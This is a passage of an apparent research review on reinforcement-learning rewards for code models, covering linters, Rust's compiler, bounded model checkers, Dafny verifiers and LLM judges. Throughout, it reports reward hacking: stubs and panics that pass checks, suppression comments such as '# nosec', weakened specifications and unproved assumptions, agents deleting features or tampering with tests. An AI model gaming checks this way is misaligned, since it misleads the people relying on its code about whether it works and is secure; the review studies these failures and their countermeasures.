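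Very small models again fared worse. In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B on MBPP. When penalties from the linter Ruff were the only reward, the models tended to write shorter programs with fewer alerts, but these programs were not reliably more correct. Combining the linter with unit tests reduced this tendency and raised the share of problems solved by up to 13 percentage points.

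There is less evidence from other languages. *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation* (2025) trains a model to write functions in Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. The reward weights compiling at 0.3, passing security rules at 0.5 and answer format at 0.2. None of these terms measures whether the function does what the prompt specifies, so an empty function could earn full or nearly full reward. The paper prioritizes security because one vulnerability can compromise an entire contract, but a contract that silently does nothing when it should pay someone is also a serious failure.

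*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a trained model instead of an analyzer to judge whether code is vulnerable. To discourage empty answers, it also rewards programs that stay close in length and structure to what the code model wrote before this training.

For larger models, the nearest evidence comes from *Beyond Passing Tests*, which includes both a review and new experiments. The experiments used a combined reward to train two Gemma 4 models, one with 31 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The trained models produced 13.6 and 14.9 fewer maintainability alerts per thousand lines than the original models.

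The mixture-of-experts model's score on HumanEval+ rose 3.7 points after training, which is within the margin of error. The 31-billion-parameter model lost roughly 8 to 11 points, but so did copies trained by ordinary fine-tuning and on preference pairs, so the reward was probably not the cause. The model also showed no loss on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. HumanEval+ is an old benchmark that the model may have seen in training, and the model's initial score of 96% was already near the maximum. On this evidence, a combined reward doesn't necessarily harm functional correctness at 31 billion parameters. But no run used an analyzer-only reward, so REAL's finding that larger models lose less from that kind of reward remains untested above 8 billion parameters.

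## Rewards from memory-safety checks

A static analyzer reports code that matches a list of patterns, whereas a memory-safety check covers a whole class of errors, such as every write outside a buffer. Training against such a check leaves a model fewer ways to earn a reward for dangerous code, but doesn't reduce the ways it can earn one for useless code. The two best-developed checks of this kind are the ownership rules in Rust's compiler and bounded model checkers for C.

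### What Rust's compiler rules out

In Rust, each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment, a value can have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces these rules, rejects programs that could use memory after freeing it.

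Suppose a program holds a packet in a buffer called `buf` and moves the name to the front:

```rust
buf[..n].copy_from_slice(&buf[1..1 + n]);
```

The compiler rejects this line because it borrows `buf` for writing and reading at once. The equivalent `memcpy` in C compiles, although the C standard does not define what happens when the two regions overlap. Rust's `buf.copy_within(1..1 + n, 0)` handles the overlap correctly, so a reward for compiling would teach the model something useful here.

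The borrow checker also raises false alarms. For example, it rejects a program that uses ordinary indexing to hold writable references to two separate halves of a buffer. C programs often keep several pointers to the same data, so C-to-Rust translators often run into the borrow checker's rules. In one example from *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), a translation fails to compile because it takes two writable borrows of the same output reference.

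The borrow checker does not check whether an index is in range. Rust does that while the program runs, and the program panics if the index is too large. The overflowing `copy_name` might become:

```rust
fn copy_name(pkt: &[u8], out: &mut [u8]) -> i32 {
    if pkt.is_empty() { return -1; }
    let n = pkt[0] as usize;
    out[..n].copy_from_slice(&pkt[1..1 + n]);
    out[n] = 0;
    n as i32
}
```

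This code compiles and earns the full compile reward. If the length byte is 200 and the buffer holds 16 bytes, the program panics instead of writing past the end. An attacker can no longer corrupt memory but can still crash the program. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) lists functional correctness and freedom from panics among the properties that compiling does not establish.

Real translations show the same pattern. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, without further training, to translate six interpreters. They also translated a version of one of them, the JavaScript interpreter mujs, with 20 old vulnerabilities put back. The translation removed 14 and turned four into other kinds of failure, such as running out of stack space. The remaining two had been stack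 exhaustion bugs from the start. No memory corruption survived, though some of the published fixes may have been in the model's training data.

All six translations passed every test the agents could see, but they passed only 62% to 92% of the tests written separately to check them. Code that satisfies the borrow checker can therefore still do the wrong thing fairly often.

### Searching every execution up to a limit

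CBMC is a bounded model checker, which means that it searches executions up to a limit for one that breaks a rule. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the search as a formula, which in simplified form is

$$\Phi(\tau) = E(\tau) \wedge \neg P(\tau)$$

Here $E(\tau)$ is true if $\tau$ is a possible execution within the chosen limits, and $P(\tau)$ is true if that execution breaks no rule. If no execution makes $\Phi$ true, the program is safe, but only within those limits.

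A CBMC harness for `copy_name` could look like this:

```c
void check(void)
{
    size_t pkt_len, out_size;   /* any values */
    __CPROVER_assume(pkt_len <= 300 && out_size <= 300);
    unsigned char *pkt = malloc(pkt_len);
    char *out = malloc(out_size);
    __CPROVER_assume(pkt && out);
    copy_name(pkt, pkt_len, out, out_size);
}
```

CBMC rejects the overflowing version because the harness's assumptions allow a long name and a small buffer. If the harness also assumed that both buffers hold at least 256 bytes, a length stored in one byte (at most 255) could never overrun either buffer, and the overflowing version would earn the full reward.

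A loop limit that is too low can also hide bugs, as in the earlier CBMC example, but *HarnessLLM* (2026) points out that a high one can exhaust the checker's memory.

Assumptions about inputs and limits on loops are a normal part of using these tools. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 verification tasks in 24 open-source C and Rust projects and found that about 63% contained assumptions about the inputs and 54% set limits on loops. They also found mistakes in the stated properties of 35 harnesses across ten projects. A training run needs a harness for every task, and a careless assumption in one of them rewards the same unsafe code every time the task comes up.

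CBMC has 17 built-in checks but enables only eight by default, so two rewards based on "passing CBMC" may cover different errors, depending on which checks are turned on.

### Which wrong programs still pass

Delmas and colleagues describe Kani, a model checker that applies CBMC's engine to Rust and treats a panic as a failure. The table applies when the harness is good, the usual memory checks are enabled and there is no unsafe Rust.

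| Version of `copy_name` | Rust compiler | CBMC, on the C version | Kani, on the Rust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check that the name fits | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Wrong name | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Stub that returns 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Early return of −1 for every packet | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Immediate panic, or `abort()` in C | accepts | accepts | rejects |
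| Copies only half the name | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Feng and colleagues trained a translator with only compilation as the reward, and it learned to write `panic!`. Kani would have rejected that code, but a model could still return a constant instead, which is hardly more difficult.

The early return is especially hard to exclude. Checking the caller as well can expose the stub that returns 0, but a careful caller does not use the buffer after receiving −1, so the whole program is memory-safe even though it rejects every packet.

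Copying half the name is less obvious than writing a stub and may be more harmful. If the program uses names to decide who has access, the shortened name could match somebody else's.

### Code the compiler does not check

Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`. Inside it, they may use five kinds of operation, as *Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience* (2025) counts them, whose safety the compiler leaves to the programmer. One is reading or writing through a raw pointer, which works much like a pointer in C. The copying lines of `copy_name` could become:

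```rust
unsafe {
    std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(pkt.as_ptr().add(1), out.as_mut_ptr(), n);
    *out.as_mut_ptr().add(n) = 0;
}
```

Without a length check, this version overflows the buffer, as the C version does. It also compiles, so a compile reward is the same for this version, the panicking version and the correct one.

A translator can score well on a compile reward while giving up nearly all the safety that Rust offers. *AdaTrans* (2026) tested C2Rust, a tool that translates C into Rust by fixed rules, on 104 problems. Its output compiled for 100 of them, which would earn 96% on a compile reward, but 97.94% of the lines were inside unsafe blocks.

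A reward that combines compiling with unit tests can give full marks to code that relies heavily on raw pointers. Wang and colleagues also used C2Rust to translate their six interpreters. Four of the translations passed every provided test, although each contained between about 1,200 and 7,700 raw pointer declarations.

The reward therefore has to count unsafe code separately, for example by subtracting a small penalty for each unsafe line. This is a rough measure, because an unsafe block can be correct and some low-level code needs one. Like the generic checks, the penalty has to be combined with a measure of whether the code works.

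The penalty matters more for some tasks than others. In the *AdaTrans* tests, a language model prompted without examples used unsafe blocks in only about 1% of its translated files. The TRAVEL experiments show that operating-system code is different.

### TRAVEL and its missing unsafe term

TRAVEL is a method for training models to translate C into Rust. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B and CodeGemma 7B in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*.

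First, a 32-billion-parameter model searched for good translations of programs from xCodeEval, a collection of programming problems. It reasoned in steps and followed rules such as using Rust's ownership types instead of `malloc`, and references instead of raw pointers. The search produced 16,639 examples of C code, reasoning and working Rust code. The smaller models learned to imitate these examples, then trained with GRPO on the reward

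$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{exec}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{reason}}$$

The execution reward $r_{\text{exec}}$ is −1 if the translation does not compile or passes no test. Otherwise, it is the share of tests the translation passes. The reasoning reward $r_{\text{reason}}$ comes from a separate model trained to predict how well a line of reasoning would do on the tests.

This design rewards stubs less than the reward ladders described earlier do, because compiling alone earns no credit. A stub earns reward only if it happens to pass a test or the reasoning model overrates it.

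On 515 held-out xCodeEval programs, the share that Qwen 7B translated correctly rose from 38.8% to 68.3% after imitation and to 71.1% after reinforcement learning. Qwen 3B's share rose from 18.1% to 57.9% and then to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the compile rate for both models. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models became less conservative once the reward favored correct behavior.

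The researchers also tested the models on 100 functions from Huawei products and 107 from the Linux kernel. Each cell below gives the percentage of functions before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and functions | Compiles | Contains unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Huawei | 20 → 49 → 49 | 22 → 11 → 5 |
| Qwen 3B, Linux | 7 → 28 → 40 | 28 → 9 → 10 |
| Qwen 7B, Huawei | 20 → 51 → 54 | 25 → 10 → 19 |
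| Qwen 7B, Linux | 10 → 41 → 38 | 47 → 27 → 24 |
| CodeGemma 7B, Huawei | 9 → 35 → 39 | 12 → 7 → 3 |
| CodeGemma 7B, Linux | 3 → 13 → 20 | 16 → 5 → 8 |

Luo and colleagues report that TRAVEL's unsafe rate on both sets was about 13 percentage points lower than the average of the methods they compared it with, most of which only changed the prompt. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the unsafe rate in three of the six cases and raised it in the other three. Across all six, the number of translations with unsafe code fell from 156 to 72 after imitation and was 73 after reinforcement learning.

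So the reward did not cause the fall in unsafe code, and no part of it measures such code. Even the reasoning reward was trained on test results, and an unsafe translation can pass tests. The likely cause is the training examples, which came from a search in which the model was told to avoid raw pointers. The fall could also reflect the contest-style problems, which rarely need unsafe code. The published comparisons don't separate these two explanations.

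An explicit penalty for unsafe code might not have helped much in this setup. After imitation learning, neither Qwen model used unsafe code in any of the 515 held-out xCodeEval translations, and reinforcement learning used problems from the same collection. If the training had included kernel code, the models would have produced some unsafe code to penalize.

The unsafe rates are also a poor measure of how many usable safe translations the models produced, because they cover all the translations, including the many that did not compile. Neither the Huawei nor the Linux functions had tests, so nobody knows how many of the safe translations were correct.

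### Few runs reward memory safety itself

No published run appears to train a code-writing model only on memory-safety verdicts from bounded model checkers such as CBMC, ESBMC and Kani. The same seems true of Miri, which detects undefined behavior while running a Rust program, and of sanitizers, which add memory checks to compiled C. Related work uses such tools for other purposes. *HarnessLLM* has language models write harnesses for Kani, and *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to filter an analyzer's warnings.

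The need for a sound harness for every function is probably a bigger obstacle than speed, since 97.2% of the verification tasks that Kolyakov and colleagues ran finished within their time and memory limits.

The closest large experiment rewards much more than memory safety. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write programs along with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. Most of the experiments use Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The reward depends on what each program is specified to do, unlike a generic check, but part of it covers memory errors.

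The verifier splits each task into proof obligations, which are facts it has to prove. The reward sorts them into five categories and computes

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where $r_c$ is the share of obligations in category $c$ that the program meets and $w_c$ is the category's weight. When the model writes the code as well as the proof, postconditions (what the program must deliver) have a weight of 1. Preconditions and safety have 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each. Safety includes array bounds, null pointers and division by zero. A program that passes full verification gets a bonus of 2, for a maximum of 3.

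In a task with all five categories, safety therefore makes up a fifth of $\Omega$. A stub that meets every obligation except the postconditions would get 0.6 out of 3, compared with 0.8 with equal weights. Ma and colleagues chose unequal weights because, with equal ones, a program that proved no postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case, so the update could push the model in the wrong direction.

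Safety can also count for less than its weight suggests. The number of obligations in each category comes from the specification with the program's body removed, and $\Omega$ skips any category that has none. If that count is zero for safety, a model whose code makes a bad array access loses only the bonus.

A model can cheat a verifier even when the verifier makes no mistakes. It can weaken the specification or add a statement that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove, much as a comment can suppress an analyzer's warnings. An automatic audit subtracts 1 from the reward for a changed specification and 3 for an unproved assumption. In one training episode, the specification was impossible to satisfy, but the model added an assumption and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit penalized it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the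 audit.

Training with the detailed reward raised the share of held-out Dafny programs that a 35-billion-parameter model could write and prove from 66.1% to 93.5%. A reward of 1 for full verification and 0 otherwise raised it only to 71.0%, since it gave no information when every attempt failed. Models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gained 8 to 13 points with the detailed reward. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. But they chose the checkpoint for the simpler reward the same way, and chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between the two rewards.

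The experiment shows that a verifier can provide a strong reward when a fixed specification defines the program's purpose. No run used only safety obligations, so the experiment does not show what a model would learn from them alone. In another Dafny experiment, reported in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the reward rose during training, but the paper warns that some of the gain could come from valid syntax or from changes to the problem that the checks did not catch.

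### A language model in place of the verifier

A language model can judge memory safety without a solver and always gives an answer. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, Li and Song (2026) compared four models with three conventional verifiers on 2,786 tasks from SV-COMP 2026, covering memory errors, leaks and integer overflow. The language models analyzed each program one function at a time. They summarized what each function requires and does, then used that summary to check its callers.

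| Tool | Bugs missed, of 1,266 | False alarms, of 1,520 safe cases | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85 | 330 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 106 | 424 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 |

In the table, a "positive" is a bug, following the paper's scoring formula and discussion. One sentence in the paper instead defines a positive as a safe program, which would swap the first two columns.

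Sonnet 4.6 missed almost no bugs, so it is useful for finding them. It would be risky as a reward because it flagged 23% of the safe cases, including 251 of the 569 (44%) that build lists and other data structures. A policy that wrote a correct linked list might lose its reward almost half the time, while a stub would give the judge nothing to flag. Stronger models released since then may have lower error rates.

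The conventional verifiers were almost never wrong, but they left between 9% and 32% of the cases undecided. Giving undecided programs no reward would push the model toward code that is easy to verify, especially stubs. Leaving them out of the update avoids that penalty, but the model learns little about the programs that are hardest to check. The language model could judge only the undecided cases, which would limit the damage from its false alarms. Li and Song suggest combining their method with symbolic checks but have not yet tested a combination.

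## Silencing the check instead of fixing the code

Most checkers let programmers switch off an alert they disagree with by using a suppression directive, which is a comment, attribute or setting. If a reward only counts alerts, silencing one raises the reward as much as fixing the defect behind it. Adding unit tests to the reward catches most stubs but not silenced alerts, because the program still works on ordinary inputs.

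### Ways to turn off an alert

| Tool | Directive | What it silences |
|---|---|---|
| Flake8, Ruff (Python) | `# noqa` | every alert on the line, or only the rules it names |
| Mypy (Python) | `# type: ignore` | type errors on the line |
| Bandit (Python) | `# nosec` | security alerts on the line |
| SonarQube (Java) | `//NOSONAR` | every alert on the line |
| SonarQube (Java) | `@SuppressWarnings` | the named rules in a whole method or class |
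| Rust compiler | `#[allow(...)]` | the named warnings in the item it marks |

Rust's `allow` cannot get code past the type checker or the borrow checker, so it is mainly a problem for rewards that count warnings.

Programmers can also change a checker's settings outside the code. All five Python linters that Yang and colleagues studied accept settings from the command line, a project-wide file, a linter-specific file, or comments in the code. A model that writes a single function controls only the comments, but an agent that edits a whole repository can also change the settings files to switch off a rule for every file.

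Take the hotel-room query from earlier, which Bandit flags because it pastes a variable into SQL:

```python
# before: one alert
query = f"SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room}'"

# after: no alerts
query = f"SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room}'"  # nosec
```

The query is still open to injection. With a penalty of 1 per alert, the reward rises from −1 to 0, as it would for a parameterized query. The comment removes the alert every time, while a rewritten query may contain a mistake, so over many updates training would tend to favor the comment. In *SecureCodeRL*, which rewards a clean Bandit report, a `# nosec` comment could recover any points lost to an alert unless Bandit was set to ignore such comments.

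Some ways of silencing a checker need no directive. In the earlier temperature function, changing the declared type from `str` to `Any` removes Mypy's error about the division, because Mypy accepts every operation on an `Any` value. The program still crashes if a caller passes a string. TypeScript's `any` has the same effect. Either type can hide more errors than a `# type: ignore` comment, which covers one line, because the checker also stops checking most of what the program computes from the value.

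A broad exception handler can also silence a check for crashes. If a program fails on a malformed record, wrapping the code in `try` and `except Exception: pass` lets it continue with a missing or wrong value. Under CodeRL's reward scheme, this can raise the reward from −0.6 for a crash to −0.3 for a wrong answer. Pylint has a rule against such handlers, but a comment can disable it.

### When suppression is the right answer

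Suppressing an alert is appropriate when it is a false alarm. In that case, following the checker's advice can break working code, and leaving the alert in place makes real alerts harder to notice.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed open-source Python projects and student Java and JavaScript projects in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*. False alarms accounted for 34.4% of the reasons for suppressing or declining to fix a warning, and poorly chosen settings, such as an overly strict complexity limit, accounted for another 21.1%. In 26.8% of cases, the developers agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, often because they preferred their own coding style.

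*Quieting the Static* (2023) found that only a small share of suppressions in Java projects were for false alarms, while many postponed work the code needed. The two studies' results may differ partly because of the tools involved. Of the 158 false alarms in the newer study, 51 came from one parser that misread two JavaScript keywords.

An agent that repairs alerts therefore has to decide which ones to repair. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) makes this decision a separate step. The system uses GPT-4.1 mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, and handles one SonarQube warning at a time. A first agent reads the rule's documentation and searches the project. It then judges whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. Based on that verdict, a second agent either fixes the code or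 adds a suppression.

In one case, SonarQube warned that the method `compareNewerIsGreater` passed two version numbers in the wrong order. It called `compareNewerIsLower` with its arguments swapped. The agent looked up where the project used both methods, concluded that the swap was intentional, and added a `//NOSONAR` comment with that explanation.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It classed 696 as real and 304 as false alarms. One of the researchers then checked 291 of the verdicts by hand, one for each rule:

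| Agent's verdict | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 191 | 186 (97.4%) |
| False alarm | 100 | 81 (81.0%) |
| All | 291 | 267 (91.8%) |

Overall accuracy was 91.8%, but 19% of the warnings the agent chose to suppress were valid. Most of the warnings concerned maintainability, so many of these mistakes would do little harm, but the same error rate on security alerts would be serious.

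CodeCureAgent accepts a change if the project builds, the warning disappears without new ones appearing, and the tests pass. Suppressions met these conditions in 303 of 304 cases, compared with 665 of 696 for fixes. The conditions are useful for checking a fix, but they cannot show whether a suppression was justified, because a suppression comment changes only the analyzer's report. As a training reward, they would slightly favor calling every warning a false alarm. CodeCureAgent avoids this problem because its first agent decides whether a warning is a false alarm before any fix is attempted, and that agent isn't trained on whether the change was accepted.

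### What coding agents do

The clearest count of weakened types comes from *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026), which compared 545 TypeScript pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents with 269 from people, all involving types. The agents' pull requests added `any`, which bypasses type checks, an average of 2.16 times, nine times the human average of 0.24. The agents also used more of the other features that bypass these checks, such as asserting that a value is not null.

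This difference does not show that agents use `any` to silence errors. The study does not adjust for the size of pull requests, and a larger change has more places to put an `any`. People and agents may also have worked on different kinds of tasks. Agents also differed from one another, with Cursor adding about two and a half times as many uses of `any` as it removed and GitHub Copilot tending to remove them. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a count of keywords why an agent used `any`.

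There appears to be no comparable count of `# noqa`, `# nosec` or similar comments in agents' code. *The Verification Horizon* lists changes to test settings and build checks among the ways coding agents can get credit without fixing a bug. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) classify broad exception handlers and tampering with test settings as reward hacking. They searched 2,499 runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with tests as the reward. Simple rules flagged 546 runs, and a language model confirmed hacking in 31 of them. Those 31 runs often involved changing tests or looking for the official fix in the project's later history.

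Deleting the flagged code is a cruder way to clear an alert. Wynter (*Fixed or Deleted?*, 2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests and asked three Claude models of undisclosed size to repair them. Each model made 125 attempts in each setting. The table shows how many attempts eliminated the defect by removing the new feature, usually by deleting or emptying a file.

| Model | No checker | Checker's alerts | Alerts and a deletion check |
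|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The largest model deleted features most often when it worked alone, so greater ability did not prevent the behavior. The agents also deleted features when they had no alert count to reduce. Without a checker, they were told only to review the change and fix any problems, and deleting new code can literally satisfy that instruction. Showing them alerts made deletion more common for Haiku, hardly changed it for Sonnet and made it less common for Fable. Wynter's company sells the checker, but a separate program that did not use it classified the outcomes.

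### Whether the reward causes it

These studies observe agents after training, and the developers have not disclosed every reward they used. An agent could have learned to suppress checks from human code rather than from a reward. Hu and colleagues found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, about one for every six files, so models see many examples before reinforcement learning begins.

Researchers could test whether a reward causes suppression by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with an analyzer that applies suppression directives and one with an analyzer that ignores them, and then counting the directives each copy writes. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the claim that analyzer rewards teach models to silence alerts remains a prediction.

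The closest training evidence comes from formal verification. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write specifications for Dafny programs and rewarded those the verifier accepted. The model exploited the reward by writing specifications so weak that they were trivially true. This changed what the tool had to check, as the unproved assumption did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. In response, the researchers added a reward term that compares each specification with a reference.

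Reinforcement learning can amplify suppression only if the model sometimes tries it. Suppose one program in 1,000 contains a directive that silences an alert. With eight samples per prompt, about 0.8% of groups would contain such a program, or 16 groups in a pass over 2,000 prompts. That might be too few to matter in a short run on small, self-contained functions. The risk should be greatest for an agent whose prompt quotes an alert and asks the agent to remove it, because that agent probably tries suppression much more often.

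### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest defense is to make the checker ignore directives in the code. Semgrep does this with `--disable-nosem`, and Bandit and Flake8 have similar options. For tools without such an option, a script can strip the comments before the check.

Developers can easily miss a way of suppressing warnings when they try to block them all. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined systems that use AI to search for security flaws. Cisco's wrapper for Semgrep omits the option that disables suppression comments, so it flags `return eval(data)` but not the same line followed by `# nosemgrep`, and its reports don't mention the suppression. Another system, raptor, blocks Semgrep's suppression directives, but its optional compiler scan still allows the compiler's own.

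Ignoring suppression directives brings back the false alarms that people had silenced for good reason. In CodeCureAgent's tests, SonarQube reported that a private field was unused, although a library used it to generate code. Removing the field would have broken the program.

Ignoring suppression directives also doesn't prevent the use of `Any` or broad exception handlers, which are ordinary code. Catching those takes extra rules, such as Mypy's option to forbid explicit uses of `Any`. But such rules can also reject legitimate code, because some programs handle data whose type isn't known in advance, and some, such as a server that must keep running after a failed request, need a broad handler.

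Developers can make the checker's settings files read-only, as Wynter did with the project's rules. This can interfere with legitimate work, because most projects that use Ruff, Mypy, Flake8 or Black keep the settings in a project-wide file, which may also list the libraries the project needs. Developers can avoid that conflict by running the checker with a separate copy of the settings, stored where the agent cannot reach it. However, the agent still cannot correct a bad setting, which was a common reason for unwanted warnings in the study by Hu and colleagues.

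A reward can also charge for suppressions instead of banning them. Suppose an alert costs 1 and a suppression costs $\lambda$. If an attempted fix removes the alert with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it in place, the attempt costs $1-p$ on average. Suppressing the alert is then cheaper whenever

$$\lambda < 1 - p$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the model earns more reward on average by suppressing any alert that it can fix less than 70% of the time. These include false alarms that no reasonable edit would remove, but also real defects that are hard to fix. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes the incentive to suppress, but then a justified suppression earns no more than leaving the false alarm alone.

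A penalty for suppressing warnings works better if it counts the alerts hidden rather than the suppression comments. In the study by Hu and colleagues, one file-level comment hid three warnings at first and 56 more later, while 50.8% of the suppressions in ten Python projects hid nothing. Running the analyzer twice, once obeying suppression directives and once ignoring them, gives the number of hidden alerts but roughly doubles the analysis time.

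When an agent edits existing code, the reward function can compare the result with the earlier version and penalize only new suppressions. The same comparison can reveal deleted code. Wynter's deletion check raised the share of attempts that fixed the defect, kept the feature and compiled from 54% to 69% for Haiku, from 70% to 90% for Sonnet and from 85% to 93% for Fable, though Fable's gain could be due to chance. It also made each change 13% to 42% more expensive, because agents needed more attempts.

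The check looked only for missing or emptied files. In 21 of the study's Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted the functionality that the pull request had added, such as a validator that broke a rule about imports. A closer comparison would catch such deletions, but many real fixes also remove code.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty because its task, adding types to old JavaScript projects, should not change what the program does. After each edit, it converts the code back to plain JavaScript and compares it with the original. If an agent cannot resolve a type error without changing the program's behavior, it adds a `@ts-expect-error` comment that either explains why the code is acceptable or marks a bug for a person to review. The comparison works well for adding types, but it would reject a security fix, which has to change behavior, and accept a `# nosec`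 comment.

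## How well a clean analyzer report predicts secure code

An analyzer can be a poor reward signal even if the model never learns to silence its alerts. If insecure programs often get clean reports and secure ones often get alerts, rewarding clean reports does little to train the model to write secure code. Researchers can check for this before training by running the analyzer on a model's ordinary output and comparing the reports with another assessment of the same programs' security.

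### Counting the analyzer's mistakes

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, did this for three models and three sets of Python tasks. One set, BaxBench, asks for small web applications and tests their security by attacking the running server. In three runs of 84 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 166 applications that passed the functional tests. Semgrep and Bandit then checked them:

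| | An attack succeeded | No attack succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alert | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Clean report | 46 | 63 | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

Recall, the share of insecure applications that the analyzer flagged, was 32.4% (22 of 68). Precision, the share of flagged applications that were insecure, was 38.6% (22 of 57). Precision means little without the overall rate of insecure applications, and attacks succeeded against 41.0% of all the working applications. Flagged applications were therefore no more likely than average to be exploitable. Clean reports did not predict security either, since 42% of the clean applications were exploitable.

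For a reward, it helps to know the false-alarm rate, which is the share of secure programs that the analyzer flags. Here it is 35 of 98 (35.7%). If a clean report earns 1 and an alert earns 0, a secure program earns $1-f$ on average, where $f$ is the false-alarm rate, and an insecure one earns $1-R$, where $R$ is the recall. The average advantage of writing secure code is therefore

$$(1-f)-(1-R) = R-f$$

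On BaxBench, the difference is about −3 percentage points, so the reward would slightly favor exploitable applications over the others. That is too small to distinguish from zero, but a useful reward would need a clearly positive difference.

Attacks can miss vulnerabilities, so some of the 35 apparent false alarms in this calculation may be correct warnings. The figures also combine many tasks, but GRPO compares programs written for the same task, and the gap within a task could be larger or smaller.

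### Too few alerts or too many

The other two task sets are SecEvalPlus, whose 140 tasks each have security tests, and RiskyPy, whose 73 tasks were chosen because analyzers tend to flag their solutions. The table covers only working programs. Its last column is derived from the paper's other figures.

| Tasks and model | Working programs | Insecure | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
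| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 69.6% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |

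On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers missed about 95% of the insecure programs. If a reward were based on their alerts and 3.5% of programs had one, as with DeepSeek, about three quarters of groups of eight programs would contain no alert and so provide no training signal.

On RiskyPy, recall was high because the analyzers flagged nearly everything. DeepSeek wrote only 22 working programs with a clean report, and 16 of them were secure. That is a higher rate than among its flagged programs, but a model trained to get clean reports would mostly learn to avoid patterns that are often harmless.

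The RiskyPy figures also depend on a debatable standard of security. GPT-5.1 judged whether each program had an exploitable vulnerability in the context of the task. Two experienced engineers labeled 50 programs by the same definition and agreed on only 33. GPT-5.1 matched them on 28 of those 33, so it was reasonably reliable on the clear cases. But some of the analyzers' "false alarms" are alerts that experts would disagree about.

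Whole classes of weakness can escape an analyzer. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, collected 1,355 Python programs from security datasets, some of them model-written, and found 654 that neither Bandit nor Semgrep flagged. An agent based on GPT-5.4 nano looked for vulnerabilities in these programs and tried to exploit them, succeeding in 83 (12.7%). The confirmed weaknesses included predictable random numbers and password hashing so fast that passwords can be guessed by brute force, two classes that neither analyzer reported anywhere in the collection.

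The true share of vulnerable programs could be higher, because the agent tested only the weaknesses it suspected. It could also be lower, because the same model proposed and confirmed each weakness, and for random numbers it often showed only that the generator was not cryptographic. Most of the confirmed cases also came from a single dataset of deliberately risky code, so the 12.7% is not an estimate for ordinary model-written programs.

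### Averages that hide the mistakes

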